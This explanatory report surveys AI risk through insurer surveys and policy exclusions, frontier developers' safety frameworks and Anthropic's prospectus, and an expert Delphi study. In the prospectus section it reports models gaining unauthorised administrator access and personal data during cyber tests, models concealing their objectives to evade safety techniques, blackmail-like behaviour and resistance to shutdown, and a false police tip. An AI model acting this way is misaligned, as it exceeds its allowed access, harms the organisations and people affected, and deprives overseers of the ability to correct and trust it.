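The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the firms that underwrite at Lloyd's of London, surveyed its members in mid-2025 and received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. It offered 65 scenarios in which AI causes an insured loss and let members answer for any they knew about. Only four got enough responses to report. The LMA scored each of these from one to five for viability, which combines how AI is used today with how likely the loss is, and for magnitude, which is the share of a typical policy's limit that the loss would use. It multiplied the two scores to get an overall impact score out of 25.

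| Scenario | Viability | Magnitude | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives clients wrong advice or service (professional indemnity) | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72, moderate |
| AI malfunction takes systems offline (cyber) | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82, moderate |
| Self-driving car injures a passenger (accident and health) | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19, low |
| AI designs or makes a defective product (product recall) | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57, minimal |

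The LMA concluded that these scenarios caused only modest concern. Across all scenarios, respondents called clients' existing risk management inadequate in just 18% of responses, though in 86% they expected clients to use AI more within two to three years.

The scores rest on very few responses, at most 19 per scenario and as few as six for some. For wrong advice, the 58% who thought a loss might reach the full policy limit were probably 11 people out of 19. Many respondents told the LMA that the questions were hard to answer, because insurers collect little data on how clients use AI and have few claims to learn from. Their confidence in clients' risk management is therefore mostly opinion. In the same professional indemnity scenario, 89% considered clients' risk management adequate, but a third did not know whether clients tested their AI systems properly.

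These results are compatible with the fear of correlated losses, because the LMA asked how large each loss would be, not how many clients would suffer it together. An underwriter could expect a wrong piece of tax advice to lead to a medium-sized claim and still dread a model that gives the same wrong advice to every accountant in the country. The LMA suggests that relying on AI may resemble relying on junior staff, except perhaps in scale. A model used by a thousand accountancy firms may make the same mistake at all of them, which their junior staff would be unlikely to do. The LMA also notes that many boards of Lloyd's firms rank AI second only to geopolitics in their risk registers, which suggests more than modest concern about its effect on the firm as a whole. In a commentary for the law firm Slaughter and May, Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan point to a separate LMA report on how losses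 from generative AI could accumulate in professional liability insurance.

### From silent coverage to exclusions

Insurers wrote most of today's business policies before companies widely used generative AI, and these policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. If the bank's professional liability policy pays when an employee gives a customer negligent advice, it may also pay when an AI agent does. Insurers call this silent coverage. The law firm Fenwick explains that cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI, and technology liability policies could cover software errors, even if the policies don't mention AI.

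Silent coverage is convenient for clients, but it means insurers have taken on AI risks without charging for them or counting them. The chief executive of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI insurance, told S&P Global that insurers were "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand". Testudo stands to profit if insurers stop covering AI silently, but the LMA's respondents also found it hard to tell which clients were using AI.

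An AI exclusion is a clause that removes claims involving AI from a policy. The most widely available ones come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to attach three of them, whose wording PropertyCasualty360 (2025) published:

| Form | Type of policy | Removes cover for |
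|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation. All three forms apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as any system trained on data that can create content or responses. The forms do not specify how large a part the AI must have played. If an employee asks a chatbot to polish a letter and the letter libels somebody, the insurer and the client could disagree about whether the libel arose out of AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage.

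The ISO exclusions are narrower than their publicity suggests. They apply to general liability policies, which pay mainly for injuries, property damage and offences such as libel. If a bank's AI agent promises refunds that never come, customers who lose money as a result have suffered none of these harms. The bank would have to claim on its professional liability policy, which the exclusions do not change. The exclusions therefore do not affect coverage for much of what deployers fear most, which is the financial harm from wrong answers.

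The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone much further. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes its wording, which excludes "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by any person or entity. This covers all types of AI, including AI that the client doesn't use. Read literally, it could exclude a claim against the bank over a fraud in which criminals cloned a customer's voice. According to Francis-Pike and colleagues, Berkley has applied such exclusions to professional liability insurance, fiduciary liability insurance, and the policies that protect company directors from lawsuits.

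Berkley's exclusion would remove coverage for ordinary, independent losses as well as correlated ones. An insurer worried only about a shared fault could instead cap its total payments for AI claims. But it would still have to price the remaining coverage, which requires information about clients' AI systems that insurers mostly lack.

### How widely insurers apply the exclusions

American insurers generally need a state regulator's approval to change their standard policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. Regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by April 2026, according to CSIS, which cites the technology publication The Information. CSIS also counts more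 than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

The 80% is a share of requests, not policies, and many of the requests came from subsidiaries of the same large insurers. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. AIG told the Illinois regulator that claims from generative AI would probably increase but that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. The Decoder lists AIG, Great American and Berkley among the insurers that sought exclusions, although AIG was asking for an option it might never use.

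Before the ISO forms took effect, a founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. Later reports do not support that prediction. In July 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) still described insurers as preparing to exclude AI from some policies. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. If each record is one policy, that is a tiny share in a country with several million employers, but the share could be much larger if each is a form that an insurer attaches to many policies. The headline of a September article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), fits better with one policy per record. Two days later, *Think-tank warns brokers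 against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described most insurers as still silent on AI.

Exclusions are nonetheless becoming more common. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, an Insurance News article, describes insurers as having moved from discussing exclusions to implementing them. In it, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co says the ISO forms were an important step in helping insurers define and price AI risks. By November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. None of these reports gives the share of renewed policies that carry an exclusion, which is needed to judge how much cover companies have lost.

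### Policies that do cover AI

While some insurers exclude AI, others sell policies specifically for it. Munich Re has offered one called aiSure since 2018 to companies that build or use AI systems. The insurer's experts examine the system and base the price partly on its error rate. For some losses, the policy pays when the system performs worse than agreed, even if nobody has sued. Armilla, which sells policies backed by Lloyd's insurers, covers legal costs and damages when a model underperforms, including when it makes things up. In China, the state insurer PICC is testing a policy for AI-generated content that infringes copyright or harms someone's reputation.

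A company can buy AI insurance that does not cover the way it uses AI. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policies mainly covers companies that develop and deploy their own generative models, and may not apply to a company that only uses a service such as ChatGPT. Testudo instead planned a policy for companies that use other firms' AI systems, and it would not cover firms that develop or customise models for sale. The bank in the earlier example might therefore qualify for Testudo's policy, while its software supplier might not.

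Testudo planned to skip "invasive, time-consuming audits", which makes its policy easier to buy but leaves the company with less information about clients. Munich Re's approach provides more information but takes more work. Either insurer can protect itself by setting a low limit on what it will pay per policy. If the insurer in the earlier example paid no more than $100,000 per client, a fault that affected all 1,000 clients would cost it $100 million instead of $1 billion.

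Specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client, according to CSIS. That would easily cover the bank's unpaid refunds but not the largest lawsuits. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is demanding at least $110 million from Google over a false statement in an AI-generated search summary, The Decoder reports. Cyber insurance also began with narrow policies and low limits in the late 1990s, and CSIS estimates that it took about 20 years to mature.

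### Whether exclusions will slow adoption

CSIS argues that exclusions could slow AI adoption in the United States or, in the worst case, halt it. Many companies will not take on activities they cannot insure, and business customers often refuse suppliers that lack the right insurance. CSIS compares this to 2012, when Western sanctions cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil and Iran's exports fell sharply.

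The comparison with oil tankers exaggerates the likely effect of AI exclusions. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have liability insurance, so an uninsured ship cannot unload there. Few companies face an equivalent rule for AI. A company whose general liability policy excludes AI still has a policy to show its customers, and customers who don't read the exclusions may not object.

The company may not have read the exclusions either. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of medium and large firms believed that their insurance already covered generative AI. Many of them may have been right in early 2025, when their policies didn't mention AI, but they could go on believing it after an insurer adds an exclusion at renewal. Lucas reports that most clients have not checked. A company that doesn't notice an exclusion won't use less AI because of it, but will have to pay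 for the excluded losses itself.

AI use has continued to grow. McKinsey found many more large organisations scaling up agents in mid-2026 than a year earlier. This is weak evidence against CSIS's warning, because the exclusions were then only a few months old and probably applied to few policies. CSIS acknowledges that existing business policies generally still cover AI, so its warning concerns future renewals.

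If exclusions become standard, small firms would probably feel the effects first, since they are the least willing to pay extra for specialist cover. Broad wording could also deter companies that would accept a clear, limited exclusion. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging insurance, but Chubb, an insurer that has itself sought exclusions, also notes that wordings vary considerably and that one AI incident may involve several policies. A company could find that some of those policies exclude AI and others do not.

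### Insurance for frontier developers

A frontier developer is in a worse position than the bank, because the same fault could bring claims from all its customers. According to CSIS, OpenAI can reportedly get at most about $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to settle a single legal dispute for $1.5 billion, five times that amount, and is paying from its own funds.

The gap is far wider for the catastrophes that developers' safety frameworks address. Saeri and colleagues use a threshold of $100 billion for catastrophic economic damage, and $300 million would cover 0.3% of that. CSIS does not expect private insurers to close this gap. It recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic, correlated AI losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents.

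## What frontier developers report

Frontier developers write about the dangers of AI for two groups of readers. Their safety frameworks tell governments, researchers and customers which dangerous capabilities the developers test for and what they will do if a model has them. A prospectus, which a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, tells investors what could cost them money. Anthropic has published both, so readers can compare its two accounts of the same models.

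### Which capabilities the frameworks track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* start from what a model could do, or help somebody do, if nothing stopped it. Deployers' lists of AI risks, by contrast, mostly contain things that have already gone wrong somewhere.

| Developer and version | Main capabilities tracked | What follows when a model crosses a threshold |
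|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Help with biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI | Sufficient safeguards before release, and for the highest level during development too |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Help with chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research | Safeguards, and a public report that argues how large the remaining risk is |
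| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; models that could evade human control | A review of the safety argument before release, and for some capabilities before wide internal use |

A threshold describes an ability that the developer considers dangerous enough to need a response. OpenAI has two for each capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic relevant training create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a dangerous new one. Before OpenAI releases a High model, a panel of its own staff judges whether the safeguards are good enough and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

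Crossing a threshold therefore seldom stops a release. Developers usually respond by adding filters that block dangerous questions, setting stricter limits on who gets access, and better protecting the model's weights from theft. The weights are a file of numbers that anyone could use to run a copy of the model.

Tests often fail to settle whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, partly because there is no standard way to measure "meaningful help". Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies were cautious, but each was judging a model it wanted to sell.

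Even a single developer's list of risks depends on who asked for it. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, choosing to address it through its rules on how people may use its models. But its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers manipulation of the public, probably because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as one of four risks that developers must assess.

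The three companies also approach loss of control differently. Anthropic considers how much access a misaligned model would have and how heavily people rely on it. Google DeepMind asks whether a model understands its situation well enough and can act stealthily enough to get around basic oversight. OpenAI sets thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but the 2025 version of its framework listed the ability to undermine safeguards only as a subject for further study.

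### The promise to pause

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model's capabilities outran the safeguards the policy required, it would stop training or releasing such models until the safeguards caught up. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that a pause by one careful company could let careless ones take the lead. Its policy now separates what the company promises to do alone, mainly publishing its safety plans and regular risk reports, from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

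This brought Anthropic's commitments closer to those of its rivals, which had never promised as much. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has argued that strict measures at one company do limited good unless others adopt them.

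Anthropic told investors much the same in its prospectus. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its most advanced work unless the industry slows down together. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. That situation was supposed to trigger a pause under Anthropic's 2023 policy, but the prospectus treats it as a risk that shareholders accept when they buy.

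### Harms that other teams handle

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or impossible to repair. These criteria exclude most of what deployers worry about. A bank whose AI system quotes last year's overdraft fee can correct the error and repay the customer. Bias in lending may harm many people, but gradually, and a court can order compensation.

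Developers handle such problems outside their frontier safety frameworks and leave copyright disputes to their lawyers. OpenAI tests its models for false statements and bias. It publishes the results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, separately from the results for the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic has a usage policy and trains its models to be honest.

Some failures are too serious for a customer-service log but far too small to meet a framework's thresholds. Philadelphia police officials said an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). A false tip could send detectives after an innocent person, but it would not come near a threshold meant for mass deaths unless the same behaviour appeared in a much more powerful model.

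### The size and order of Anthropic's risk factors

A prospectus has no such lower limit, so it covers anything that could materially hurt the business, from a lost customer to a global catastrophe. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, with the SEC on 26 October. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. Those pages contain about 69,800 words, and Chakravorti puts the whole filing at 240,000.

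The rocket company SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risk factors. Meta's prospectus had 15,600 words of risk factors, according to Mills, and the prospectus of Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, had 50,400. Few people consider quantum computers a threat to civilisation, so the length of a risk section is a poor measure of danger. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's section stands out more for its contents than for its length.

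A comparison with OpenAI is not yet possible because the company does not appear to have made a prospectus public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* does name the law firms working on its listing.

The SEC requires companies to arrange their risk factors logically under headings and to put generic risks last, but companies do not have to rank them by likelihood or severity. Mowshowitz seems to comment on Anthropic's risk factors in page order, under his own headings. He starts with whether Anthropic can keep building leading models, then covers computing power, staff, money, customers and competitors. He turns next to the danger to humanity and to misaligned models, and then to lawsuits and regulation. If the filing follows that order, Anthropic starts with the risks any fast-growing technology company would fear. Anthropic's governance has its own heading, "Risks Related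 to our Governance Structure".

Anthropic has unusually large commercial risks. It has committed to pay for about $750 billion of computing according to Mills, or roughly $800 billion according to Mowshowitz. Some of these contracts require minimum payments even if Anthropic loses customers, and a default on one could lead to defaults on others. A few customers and sales channels also bring in a large part of Anthropic's revenue. An investor could lose everything from an ordinary fall in demand before any model went out of control.

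### Misalignment, misuse and insurance

Anthropic warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". In the passage ABC News quotes, it gives three possible causes: misalignment with human intentions, mistakes in specifying a system's objective, and self-preserving behaviour. The bank's complaints agent, with its false promises of refunds, is an example of a badly specified objective. Anthropic is warning about the same kind of failure in a much more powerful system that nobody is checking.

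Anthropic's most specific warnings concern its internal use of its own models, which write a large and growing share of its code and do an increasing amount of its research, including safety research. Misaligned models could undermine that work, leave weaknesses in Anthropic's systems or influence the training of later models, as Nolan reports. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes nearly the same danger as a step toward catastrophe, while Anthropic describes it to investors as a threat to its product development.

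Anthropic also admits that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. It says its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". A developer that cannot trust its tests cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold in its framework. Even honest models could be hard to supervise, because they may do more work than human reviewers can follow.

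Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals other than their assigned tasks or had tried to evade oversight. If that is right, the models were pursuing the intended goal but ignored or failed to notice the limits of the test. That distinction would probably not reassure the organisations whose systems they entered. Mills adds that Anthropic reports behaviour resembling blackmail in AI models generally, including its own, and attempts to resist being shut down.

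This is far more than deployers disclosed in the annual reports that Jaworski and Sutton examined. Anthropic may be more candid, but it also has a legal reason to report incidents, because American investors have sued companies for describing a problem as merely possible when it had already occurred.

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes misuse in language close to that of the frameworks. It says its most capable models "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It also says its safeguards against misuse are incomplete and possibly outdated, and that people have already circumvented them. The prospectus presents this risk as a reason the shares might fall, whereas a similar finding under Anthropic's own policy obliges the company to add safeguards.

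Anthropic expects, as insurers fear, that the losses from a catastrophic incident would be more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover.

### How each danger becomes a cost

A prospectus has to connect every danger to the company's finances. The passages that Nolan, Ortutay and Chakravorti quote or summarise make these connections:

| Danger | How it could cost Anthropic |
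|---|---|
| Models improve faster than safety measures | Safety incidents, government intervention, a damaged reputation |
| Misaligned models work inside Anthropic | Unreliable research, security holes, faults in later models |
| Criminals misuse Anthropic's models | Harm to the business if damage results or safeguards fail |
| Any frontier developer has a serious accident | Public backlash and sweeping regulation of the whole industry |
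| A catastrophe exceeds what insurers can pay | Losses that Anthropic cannot insure |
| The dispute with the Pentagon continues | Lost or delayed sales, and demands for extra protection in contracts |
| Anthropic talks publicly about AI risks | Opponents quote its statements in court |

Even if an accident with a rival's model harmed few people, it could seriously hurt Anthropic by leading governments to impose strict rules on all developers.

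Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made one of its safety rules a financial risk. The American government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

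Investors who want fewer such disputes will have little power to prevent them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz doubts that this arrangement protects safety, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he sees the trust as more like an ordinary governance body than one devoted to AI safety.

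Readers disagree about whether Anthropic exaggerated or softened its warnings. Mills calls them the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Both can be right, because Mills compares the warnings with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz compares them with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. The central sentence begins "Concerns have been raised", so readers can't tell whether Anthropic's management shares them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more direct under his own name, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not be mature enough to use it.

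The warnings carry some weight because they appear in a prospectus. As the news site The State of AI points out, Anthropic could talk about existential risk for years with few consequences, whereas management is legally liable for the prospectus's risk factors. But liability mainly encourages companies to list more risks. An investor can sue over a danger that Anthropic left out, but could hardly sue over one that it listed and that never happened. The prospectus is therefore good evidence that Anthropic considers catastrophe possible, but it reveals little about how likely Anthropic thinks catastrophe is.

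### Costs to people who own no shares

Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, accepts that the prospectus informs investors thoroughly, but objects that it covers job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power only as possible costs to Anthropic. To find harms that Anthropic had left out, he compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled in a research collaboration with Oxfam. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of workers losing skills because AI does part of their job. His examples of people who suffered such harms include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing text.

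He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". On AI oversight, the statement would have to show who checks the system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

The usual answer is that risk factors exist to inform investors. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research told Ortutay, a few days before Chakravorti's article, that American markets require companies to set out risks clearly so that people can decide whether to invest. On that view, a company can reasonably leave out of its prospectus any harm that will never affect shareholders. Listing more public harms might even make it harder for investors to find the risks that concern them.

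This answer justifies the prospectus but not the lack of the second document Chakravorti is asking for. His better argument is that Anthropic chose to be a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law already requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect. He says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts more than its results.

Chakravorti's examples are weaker. The Dutch fraud system was in use before Anthropic existed, and the Kenyan workers were labelling text for OpenAI. Both cases show that AI can harm people who never appear in a prospectus, but Anthropic could fairly reply that it did not cause these harms. Chakravorti also argues that harm to outsiders may eventually hurt shareholders too. To the extent that this is likely, such harm belongs among the ordinary risk factors and does not require a new kind of document.

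### Investors bought the shares

The sale went ahead despite the warnings. On 17 November, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It sold more shares than that, at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed and had raised about $93.5 billion, including extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. Without those shares, it raised $81.3 billion, still more than the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

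Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares without normal voting rights. They include Google, whose DeepMind competes with Anthropic, and AI chipmakers such as Nvidia and Broadcom.

Demand for the shares could be strong even if investors took the danger seriously. If AI destroyed humanity, people who had refused to buy the shares would be no better off than those who had bought them, so the danger gave investors little financial reason to stay away. Smaller disasters, such as a large lawsuit or a ban on Anthropic's products, would hurt its shareholders in particular, and the share price should reflect those risks.

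### Disagreement inside the companies

Anthropic acknowledges that its staff worry about existential risk when it refers to concerns "within our organization", and some have said so in public. Semafor reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. The State of AI names the researcher who resigned as Coxon, who had joined earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Coxon called the safety work there sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead.

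The colleague's estimate is not far from the chief executive's. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. People at Anthropic can therefore roughly agree about the danger and still disagree about what to do. Anthropic's leaders cite competition as the reason to stay at the frontier, while Coxon cited it as the reason good intentions there might not last. Both conclusions depend not only on the probability but also on whether a careful company can influence its competitors and whether it will remain careful under pressure from them.

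OpenAI had similar disputes earlier. Jan Leike, who led a team there on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had come second to new products. A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, and asked for protection for staff who raise concerns. These people chose to speak out, some after leaving, so their views do not show what a typical employee thinks.

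Anthropic has used staff surveys in its safety assessments. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, in February 2026, it asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, which bears on the threshold for automated research. Some of the first answers suggested that it could. Anthropic went back to those employees, concluded that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds, and reported that none of the 16 thought the threshold had been reached. The follow-up may well have corrected real misunderstandings, but Anthropic apparently questioned only the employees whose answers pointed to more danger. An employee who had wrongly said no would not have had the same chance to reconsider.

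## What experts and forecasters report

Anthropic apparently let employees reconsider their survey answers about Claude Opus 4.6 only if those answers pointed to more danger. Saeri and colleagues let all 272 experts in their study reconsider twice, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds.

### How the Delphi study worked

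The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated the risks in their own fields and could explain their ratings in writing. Before each later round, they received charts of everyone's answers, the written comments and a summary of those comments, and could then keep or change their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known professor to sway the group by reputation. Repeated rounds can also clear up misunderstandings, since two experts who disagree only because they read a definition differently may notice this in the comments. But the method does not force people to agree, and after three rounds the experts still differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe.

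The 24 risks come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, whose compilers sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven groups:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
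| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Society and environment | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system failures | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

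This list includes misalignment, which McKinsey's lists do not. It also includes risks that a bank would not find by examining its own AI systems, such as competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states).

Experts qualified for the panel with two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, more than two thirds worked at universities or other research organisations. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies and twelve in government. The panel therefore mostly represents people who study AI risks.

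### What counts as a catastrophe

Experts judged severity on a five-level scale. Each level had thresholds for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
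| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it by the most severe one, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. A risk could therefore be rated catastrophic without killing anyone. The financial threshold, a loss of $100 billion, is less than 0.1% of annual world economic output, so it is much easier to reach than the threshold of a million deaths.

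The question covered harm over five years and did not require it to come from a single event. Some experts evidently divided $100 billion by five and treated losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic. One of them argued that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, that would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

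The published probabilities count mass deaths and accumulated financial losses together. A 20% chance of catastrophe on this scale is therefore less alarming than a 20% chance of a million deaths, but the study doesn't report enough to calculate how much less.

The scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Six experts who tested the survey thought $10 billion was too low for the catastrophic threshold, so Saeri and colleagues raised it but left the level below unchanged. One participant asked which level to choose for a loss in between. In the slides *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson, one of the study's lead researchers, extends the severe level to $100 billion and assigns ambiguous cases to the lower level.

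### The five most severe risks

Experts first assumed "business as usual", in which companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. They rated these five risks as the most severe for 2025 to 2030:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
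| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

The order within the five means little because only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth in mean severity, and the intervals for the chance of catastrophe all overlap. The intervals also cover only the uncertainty from surveying these experts rather than others, so they would be just as narrow if the whole field were wrong in the same way.

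MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates mean severity as an average of the five severity levels, weighted by the probability experts give each. If experts give a risk a 60% chance of substantial harm, 30% of severe harm and 10% of catastrophe, its score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5. A risk with a 10% chance of negligible harm, 10% of minor harm, 30% of substantial harm, 20% of severe harm and 30% of catastrophe also scores 3.5, although catastrophe is three times as likely.

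This happens because the formula gives every step on the scale equal weight. Moving from severe to catastrophic adds one point, as does moving from negligible to minor, although the first step can mean hundreds of thousands more deaths and the second can mean none. A risk that reliably causes moderate harm can therefore outrank one that is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous. False information made the top five with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, while governance failure, at about 14%, did not.

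The risks also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. A model that helps somebody make a biological weapon fits both categories. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, who calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a race led a developer to release that model too early, the resulting deaths could also count under competitive dynamics.

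Experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, but adding these percentages together would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask about. If the same few disasters account for many of the 18 figures, that chance could be only slightly higher than the largest figure.

### Where misalignment ranks

Misalignment was outside the top five risks by mean severity, but experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at about 17%, roughly the same as for competitive dynamics and higher than for false information. A reader who cares mainly about the worst outcomes would rank it higher than the study's headline list does.

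The 17% probably also omits some of the danger, because the definition of dangerous capabilities includes misaligned AI systems as one way those capabilities could cause mass harm. An expert who imagined a misaligned model hacking a power grid could have counted it under either heading or both.

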